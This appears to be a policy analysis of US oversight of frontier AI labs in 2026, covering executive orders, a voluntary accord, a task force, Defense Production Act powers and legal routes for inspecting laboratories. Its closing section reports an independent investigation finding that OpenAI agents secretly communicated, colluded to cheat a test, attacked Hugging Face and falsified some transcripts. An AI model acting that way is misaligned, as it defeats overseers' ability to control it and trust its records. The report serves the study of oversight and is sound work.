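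Section 3(c) of the order makes the voluntary character explicit by stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to impose such a requirement. The order does not rule out restrictions under other laws, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under them.

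Companies therefore have practical reasons to cooperate. Ropes & Gray expects that the review periods and trusted-partner groups could become arrangements that developers feel obliged to join. Developers also know that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that suspension affects companies' compliance. A developer might well submit its next model voluntarily, but it would be doing so under threat of the same treatment, and nobody has published the limits of that threat.

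### Defenses and prosecutions under the order

Much of the order concerns cyber defense rather than AI developers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritize the security of military, intelligence and civilian government networks. He told CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools include covered frontier models where appropriate.

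He also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which repairs to distribute first. This could be valuable once a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, because companies working separately would duplicate some repairs and miss others. Funding is a problem, because the order relies on existing funds and, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The service also points out that a store of sensitive model details and threat data would attract attackers.

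In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This approach suits cases where a criminal uses AI as a tool, but it is poorly suited to a loss of control because the main computer-intrusion offences require intent. Prosecutors would struggle to show that a company intended an attack that its AI agents began on their own.

### The June memorandum

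Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 on the government's own use of AI. He told military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that any systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

The memorandum comes closer than the order to addressing loss of control because its standard includes the word "controllable". But the standard applies only to the AI these agencies adopt. An intelligence agency could reject a model that it could not reliably stop, but the developer could keep selling it to banks or running it internally.

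The memorandum also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include joint testing and technical support. Government specialists might then help a laboratory protect its models from theft, which would address part of the concern about China. However, they would be there at the company's invitation and could not demand access to anything.

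The two June documents are in some tension, because the order has officials examine the companies' models for danger while the memorandum makes the national-security agencies rely more heavily on the same models. An agency that uses a model every day may be slower to conclude that it is unsafe.

### CAISI's reduced role

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.

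CAISI cannot compel companies to provide a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. Access after release is an advantage over the June order, whose access period ends before even the trusted partners have the model. Users often discover abilities that testers missed, and an evaluator that still has access can check for them. The Congressional Research Service criticizes the agreements for leaving out some frontier companies and for not making the testing transparent to the public.

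Trump's order does not mention CAISI. Officials designing the review must consult NIST, but only through the commerce secretary. The May draft had them consult NIST's director directly, BGR found. This small formal change matters somewhat more because the dismissal of CAISI's new head and the reported stop-work order for its staff had already weakened the body best placed to examine risks other than hacking.

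Giving the NSA the main role is defensible as long as hacking is the only concern, since much of the evidence is secret. But letting CAISI decline as a result would be a mistake, because outside scientists can check evaluations of biological risk, or of an agent's tendency to escape its limits, only if those evaluations are unclassified.

### The confidential framework

By 9 September the administration had a framework for carrying out the order's review, but had not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump that day, urging him to publish it. The signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress, and also Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets and usually oppose new regulation.

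The coalition wanted the public to know the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality. It argued that a process giving the government early access to such powerful technology needs public oversight, and that Congress cannot write good rules on frontier AI without knowing what the administration is already doing.

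It also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put small and open-source developers at a competitive disadvantage, because they would not know what the government expects of them. Open-source developers have more need than OpenAI or Google to understand the review in advance, because they publish their models for anyone to copy and cannot take one back if officials later object.

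There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If a developer knew the questions, it could train its model to pass, or to score just low enough to avoid being covered. Published results could also show a hostile government which attacks American officials fear most.

These reasons do not justify keeping the procedure secret, and on this point the coalition has much the better argument. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but contains no instruction to keep the voluntary framework secret. The administration could publish who may apply, how long a review normally takes, what officials do with the results and how a company can dispute them, without revealing any test questions.

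The letter warns that the framework brings the power to deny or restrict public access to a model, but the order's text grants no such power. Either the signatories overstated the danger, or the framework contains something that the order does not. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and that is a reason to publish the framework.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies reached a one-page agreement that he calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The International Association of Privacy Professionals called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in Duball's article *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What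 is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Together with the White House's later account of the commitments, they come to this:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and tries to prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
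- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and fix any problems.
- **An external auditor.** The company hires an independent auditor to examine its models.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's board reviews whether it is keeping to the accord.

This covers more than the June order does. It includes biological and chemical dangers, and it applies during training, when a model may already be able to cause harm. If the companies make a serious effort to follow it, their own staff could catch the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

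The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Such an audit would catch an agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative, but a model built to excel at hacking, and that hacks whatever a customer tells it to, could pass.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord as nonbinding, and the phrase "morally binding" in Duball's title has no legal meaning. The accord may still have an indirect legal effect, because a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never held one might face an FTC case for deceiving consumers. The commission could not, however, use the accord to demand an audit in advance.

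At their meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies set dates for hiring auditors and convening boards. They also committed to announce by 31 December how they would introduce controls to keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. They agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to measure against. An auditor could usefully spend that month improving a draft. But the standards remain internal, and the reported terms give no official the right to approve them or to read the audits.

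### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

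The Force first met on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to the Wall Street Journal's description of the charter, summarized in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force will review the risks of AI and how the government now learns of hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements to the federal response under existing legal authorities. Officials told the Journal that industry would continue to take the lead in managing the risks.

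At that meeting the Force divided its work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate working group on carrying out the accord.

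Michael's committee has the most useful assignment for an emergency, which is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. With such a channel, OpenAI might have reported the July attack in a standard form, and officials might have known who should respond.

The Force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No reported term of its charter gives it the means to enforce that warning. According to Hindustan Times, the charter does propose studying whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would be a real change in policy, but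 the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The White House said the term formally began at the 15 October meeting, so the report should be due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, it would be due on 1 February. The charter allows the Force to continue for longer or pass its work to an agency, so the report may come after 12 February.

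The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. Separately, the Force is commissioning a risk study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Sacks, a former adviser who told frightened companies in September to slow down on their own, co-chairs the council and will lead the study. His advice to the companies does not disqualify him, but it is a reason to check whether the study covers the case for mandatory rules fairly.

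Clayton expects rules to emerge through dialogue, and points to the risk models that banks and financial firms developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. But laws passed by Congress let those regulators examine and punish the companies they talk to, so the comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the House bill on government auditors, similarly complained to CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization.

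By early December the Force had set up its committees, produced the commissioned study and agreed on the dates with the companies. CNA's account of the 3 December meeting mentions no finished incident-reporting system. Officials repeated at the meeting that the AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a 13 October memorandum and announced it on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities, and will write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Stephen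 Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

That guidance could give the accord more weight than its legal status suggests. If prosecutors treat a company more leniently because it had working controls and an honest auditor, its lawyers will have a reason to insist on both. But the memorandum mainly concerns foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and it also calls for the task force to advise on laws that support innovation without "burdensome regulation".

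### Policies and demands compared

In the table, "partly met" means that a policy provides some of what the campaigners want but is voluntary, covers only some of the risks, or is still in progress. Emergency planning includes reporting channels and protective measures. No policy fully meets any of the demands.

| Policy | Mandatory testing | Inspection | Power to stop a model | Emergency planning |
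|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Partly met: voluntary tests of hacking ability | Absent: access to the model only | Absent | Partly met: stronger networks and a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 | Absent: a design standard for systems that agencies adopt | Absent: security work by agreement with companies | Absent: agencies can only decline to adopt a model | Partly met: protection of data centres and AI technology |
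| CAISI's testing agreements | Partly met: voluntary, with some developers | Absent: access to models only | Absent | Absent |
| White House accord | Partly met: companies monitor their own models | Partly met: auditors whom the companies hire | Absent: companies fix problems themselves | Absent |
| Super Intelligence Force | Absent: its report will discuss standards | Absent | Absent | Partly met: committees on incident response and infrastructure |

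## Legal power to demand information and enter a laboratory

No policy Trump has adopted lets federal officials enter a laboratory that refuses to admit them. The Defense Production Act comes closer, because one section expressly mentions inspecting premises. But Congress limited that power to the Act's own purposes, and the Act was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Officials who use the power must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

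### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 is one of the Act's general provisions, in Title VII. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* and allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports and record-keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's records, "premises or property". He does not have to declare an emergency first. Read on its own, the section would let him order a laboratory to list every model in training, question its chief scientist under oath and send officials to inspect its offices.

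Section 705 of the DPA lets the president use these powers only where he considers them necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act and its regulations and orders. Those purposes include studying how well American industry can support the national defense. The DPA contains no safety code for inspectors to enforce at an AI laboratory. An official using section 705 would need a reason connected with defense.

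In a typical study, announced in November, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon will survey about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

Congress also required the president to make rules for these investigations. As PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* summarizes them, an investigation can begin only after the appropriate officials have defined its purpose, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Officials could write down a purpose in an hour, but they could not carry out a general inspection. If CAISI or the NSA had already tested the model under investigation, the company could argue that the government had the data it needed.

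Under the text in PocketLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a company can ask for the information it hands over to be kept confidential. Anyone who then willfully discloses it faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The president can lift this confidentiality if he decides that it harms the national defense. The fine is tiny compared with the value of a frontier model's weights, so a laboratory would probably also want to control where officials stored any copies.

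### Is the Act still in force?

The Act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed extending them to 11 December. Trump signed the resulting funding law a month later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) confirms that the final law gave the same December date to a chemical-fee programme from the same part of the draft.

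Trump's conduct also suggests that the extension took effect. On 22 October he invoked the DPA to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). He relied on purchasing and financial powers that would have expired if the Act had lapsed. Congress therefore very probably extended the Act, but only by about ten weeks.

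A longer renewal of the Defense Production Act is uncertain. The 2014 renewal lasted five years, and the 2019 renewal, which passed as part of the annual defense authorization bill, lasted six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says this year's defense bill faces an "uncertain and politically complicated future".

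Some members of Congress also want to change the Act before renewing it. In June Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, proposed allowing the use of its powers to direct industry only during declared emergencies and disasters (Davidson 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Congress may well pass another short extension, but it let the Act lapse in 1990.

A lapse would end most of Title VII, including section 705. The termination clause in Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter* exempts only three sections. One protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the Act. Another allows reviews of foreign investment, which could produce information about a laboratory with a foreign investor. The third allows companies to make voluntary agreements to support national defense. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes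 how Trump used it in June to bring arms manufacturers together over munitions shortages. Laboratories could perhaps use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous models, but no company would have to join.

Section 705, however, gives the president its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Government lawyers could argue that this phrase would have no effect if the section expired with the rest of the Act. A laboratory would answer that Congress listed the sections that survive and left this one out. Even if the government won, it would gain little, because during the extra two years the president could use the powers only to administer an Act that had mostly expired.

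### Biden's reporting order

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden used section 705 to have the Commerce Department require AI companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model could still help someone design a pathogen.

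Developers above the threshold had to report three kinds of information:

- their training plans and activities, and how they protected training from interference;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Companies also had to report the location and capacity of very large computing clusters, meaning linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running constantly at its maximum, would reach the reporting threshold for training a model, 10²⁶ operations, in a little under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer, so the government could have learned about the machines before a company finished training a model on them.

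In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on the reporting duty.

Biden had used only part of section 705. He asked for reports and did not try to send anyone into a laboratory.

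### Did Biden exceed the statute?

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden exceeded his authority under section 705 of the Defense Production Act when he required AI developers to report to the government. In her view, section 705 serves the Act's purpose of keeping essential goods and services available for national defense. Presidents have used the Act to obtain ventilators, vaccines and rare earth minerals, but AI was not in short supply, and the reports Biden required looked to her like preparation for future regulation. She also doubts that a court would find such an important power in general wording, an objection that is stronger against orders restricting a model.

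The reply begins with the Act's definition of "national defense". Congress has widened it several times since 1950, and it now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, whether physical or "cyber-based". A model that can help someone shut down a power grid bears on protecting infrastructure. Mehra concedes that the wording is broad, and she thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

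Her argument is also weaker against the reporting duty than against other parts of Biden's order. She criticizes him for addressing bias, fraud and lost jobs, but those concerns appear in the order's general statements of purpose. The reporting duty applied to very large models and computing clusters, and Biden justified it by citing national defense and critical infrastructure.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, object on more practical grounds. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the Act, and think its information power is for finding weak points in supply chains. They were writing about a plan to make laboratories submit models for government vetting. That goes further than the reports Biden required, because a company can report its test results without giving the government the model. The case for using section 705 is considerably stronger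 for those reports than for compulsory testing.

Critics also object to how far presidents have already stretched the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties use it to subsidize favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". This long practice might help the government in court, but it could equally persuade a judge that a limit is needed.

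Mehra suggests a possible limit based on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision that required a clear connection between a president's order and the purpose of the statute behind it. For AI, she would require a concrete link to defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures that meet a real defense need.

A president could meet that test more easily now than in 2023. The military relies more heavily on frontier models under Trump's June memorandum, so their reliability is now a matter of defense supply. The president could also cite the July attack on Hugging Face as a specific threat. An order for test results and incident reports on models that the Pentagon uses would therefore have a good chance in court, and a better one than an order to disclose every internal experiment because some future model might escape.

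The administration would also find it awkward to argue that the Act does not cover AI. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use Title I, the Act's much stronger power to direct companies, against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Republicans had criticized even Biden's modest reporting duty as overreach. It adds that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to claim that AI is outside the Act, but does not make every demand lawful.

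### Getting through the door

Even when Congress has authorized officials to inspect a building, they may still need permission to enter it. Congress once authorized workplace-safety inspectors to enter businesses without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho refused to let an inspector in, and the Supreme Court ruled for him. The word "premises" in section 705 would not by itself allow an official to enter a laboratory that refused entry.

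Federal officials who arrive at a laboratory unannounced can enter most easily by consent. Somebody with authority over the building can admit them, limit the visit to certain rooms or systems, and later ask them to leave. The consent must be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a woman had not consented to a search when she let officers in after they told her they had a warrant. A court might likewise find that a laboratory had not consented if officials claimed that section 705 left it no choice. Officials may also need consent from another company, since laboratories often train models in data centres that belong to cloud providers.

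Consent is probably the most likely route into a laboratory, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason to cooperate. Rozenshtein recounts an observation by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, that a potential power is sometimes enough to get results without anyone invoking it. A laboratory's lawyers might decide that a supervised tour was less risky than a court case that could set a precedent.

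If the company refuses, officials can seek a criminal search warrant. A judge must find probable cause that the search will find evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Prosecutors can apply without telling the company and sometimes get a decision within hours. A warrant would suit a case in which a company had lied to federal officials about a model or an employee had stolen one, but not one in which a laboratory was merely careless, because building a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime.

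An administrative warrant does not require evidence of a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco man refused to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but held that a judge could issue it without suspicion of a violation in that particular home, if the inspection followed reasonable standards set by law or by the agency. In *Barlow's*, the Court applied this approach to workplaces and accepted that an agency could obtain such warrants without warning the owner.

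The Constitution therefore allows a surprise inspection of a laboratory, but officials would need a lawful inspection scheme with neutral rules for choosing whom to visit and limits on what to examine. The Commerce Department might try to create one under section 705, for example by inspecting every company above a computing threshold once a year. But it would have to show that the scheme served the Act, and it could hardly write sound rules in a few days. A president who began creating the scheme after an alarming report about a laboratory would be too late to inspect that laboratory this way.

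In an emergency, officials can enter without any warrant if waiting for one would allow serious and immediate harm. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed firefighters to enter a burning furniture store and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but it required a warrant for investigators who came back weeks later.

If a laboratory's AI agents were attacking a hospital from servers in the building, and the company would not or could not stop them, officials could very probably enter without a warrant to cut the connection. They would have a much weaker case for doing so if a whistleblower said that a model in training might become dangerous by spring. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so entering without one is harder to justify if officials have even a few hours to spare. Once the attack had stopped, investigators would need consent, a warrant or a subpoena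 to examine the company's records.

The last exception is for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect frequent inspection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise inspections were necessary to stop it, and the statute gave owners notice of inspections and limited when and what the police could inspect.

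AI companies do not fit this exception today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had placed only four industries in that group: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The government's best argument would be that frontier AI, unlike a hotel, poses an obvious danger to the public. But the exception also depends on detailed regulation, and frontier AI has hardly any. A laboratory could cite Trump's order of 2 June, which disclaims any mandatory licensing for new models.

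*Patel* also limits demands for records. The Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand or face punishment. The Court held that before the government punishes a business for refusing, the business must normally have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. Under that rule, an official could not lawfully demand a laboratory's test results on the spot and have the manager arrested for refusing. A subpoena avoids this problem because the company can challenge it before facing punishment, but the challenge takes time.

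These limits may deter officials less than they would deter police. Judges often exclude illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials, which matters little to officials who want to learn about a danger and do not plan to prosecute. A laboratory could sue afterwards, but the officials would already have the information.

### Other ways to obtain information

The Federal Trade Commission has two powers that do not depend on the DPA. It can order companies to file special reports for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report on investments and partnerships in AI, and its staff published their report a year later. In an investigation, it can also issue civil investigative demands, which compel documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow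 a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

In the investigation that became public in September, the FTC could use these demands to obtain safety records. It might bring an ordinary deception case by comparing a company's public claims about safety with its internal test results. It could also argue that weak controls are an unfair practice. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the commission pursue such a claim against a hotel group whose poor cybersecurity had exposed customers' data. The argument would be harder to make about a model that has never left the laboratory, because the commission must link the practice to consumer harm. Neither power lets its staff enter a building to test a model.

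In a declared emergency, IEEPA also lets the president demand sworn reports and business papers about the foreign-linked transactions it covers, according to the statute's text in a document released by the Brennan Center (2020). Those records could show which Chinese customers had used a model, or whether a foreign investor had gained access to its weights. The power would not cover a purely American laboratory's tests of its own model, and because it applies to documents and reports, it does not help officials enter a laboratory.

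Federal contracts offer the simplest legal route into a laboratory. An agency buying AI services can require access to staff, records and systems at short notice. By signing, the company consents before any crisis begins, but only to what the contract covers. A clause covering the model that the Pentagon buys might not extend to a more powerful version that the company keeps for its own researchers.

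The government can change its standard contract terms quickly, but it cannot count on every company to accept them. In January Hegseth told the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, and Anthropic resisted, as Rozenshtein describes. A president who required every federal contractor to admit safety inspectors would also face a legal challenge. *Reich* concerned an order on federal contracting, so the government would have to show how the inspections served its interests as a buyer. That would be fairly easy for models it uses and harder for the rest of the company's work.

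### The routes compared

The times in the table are rough estimates. For section 705, they assume that the Act is in force.

| Route | Who may use it | How fast | What it reaches | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Any agency | Minutes to days | Whatever the company agrees to show | Refuse, set limits or withdraw consent |
| DPA section 705 order or subpoena | The president or an agency acting for him | Weeks, or months if the company goes to court | Reports, records and testimony connected with the Act | Challenge the link to national defense; comply under protest and seek a restraining order |
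| Administrative warrant | An agency with a lawful inspection scheme, if a judge approves | Hours to days once the scheme exists; months to create it | Premises and records within the warrant | Challenge the scheme or the warrant, often only after entry |
| Criminal search warrant | Federal investigators and prosecutors, if a judge approves | Hours to days once they have evidence of a crime | Evidence of the suspected crime | Seek the return of property or exclude the evidence at trial |
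| Urgent circumstances | Officials responding to immediate danger | Immediately | What they need to end the danger | Sue afterwards or exclude the evidence at trial |
| Closely regulated industry | Nobody at present, for AI | Immediately, if Congress created a suitable scheme | What the scheme covers | Argue that AI does not qualify or that the scheme gives officials too much discretion |
| FTC orders and demands | The FTC | Weeks to months | Documents, written answers and testimony | Ask the FTC to narrow the demand, then oppose enforcement in court |
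| IEEPA records demand | The president, in a declared emergency | Days to weeks | Records of covered foreign-linked transactions | Dispute the foreign link in court |
| Contract access | The agency that holds the contract | As fast as the contract requires | Staff, records and systems named in the contract | Decline the contract or dispute the clause |

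## How a rapid inspection of a laboratory would work

US officials do not appear to have carried out a rapid inspection of a frontier laboratory. The closest case was in the summer of 2026, when three private researchers conducted an investigation at OpenAI at the company's invitation.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, the independent evaluator, sent two staff to study how OpenAI's agents behaved in the July attack on Hugging Face. A researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, joined them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they planned to spend two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the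 attack ended.

OpenAI gave the team transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems itself. It also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

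The choice of records mattered a great deal. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for any agent that had used the main communication channel. The team expanded and revised its report significantly after each return visit. If the team had left after two days as planned, it would have relied on OpenAI's judgment of which records were relevant.

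METR found that agents meant to work in isolation had set up a way to communicate, and that the attack grew out of their joint attempts to cheat on a test. It estimated that its records covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main channel. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, and METR could not rule out that agents had also deleted or changed some records without leaving a trace.

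Other gaps came from the agreed scope, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's planned fixes would prevent a repeat. An official deciding whether OpenAI could safely continue would have wanted those answers most.

The team also had far too much to read. It used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, largely to run AI agents that did much of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the team.

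OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Examiners with legal authority would have less reason for this concern because they would depend less on invitations.

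### Have the companies kept their September pledges?

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a laboratory with continuing access. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

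Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

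Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as a partner on 18 September, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which several evaluators argue that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with.

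OpenAI has begun a more limited arrangement, and on 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and does not let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

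In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and on the published terms he is right.

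Gyges thinks even Anthropic's version is a poor check. He argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point matters most for a presidential response, because a company is most likely to withdraw access when it has something serious to hide.

### What starts an inspection, and who goes

Officials would need a reason to inspect that they can recognize quickly, such as an incident report, a whistleblower's account, or a sudden jump in a model's abilities that the company cannot explain. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI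 was slow to notice its own agents' part in the July attack.

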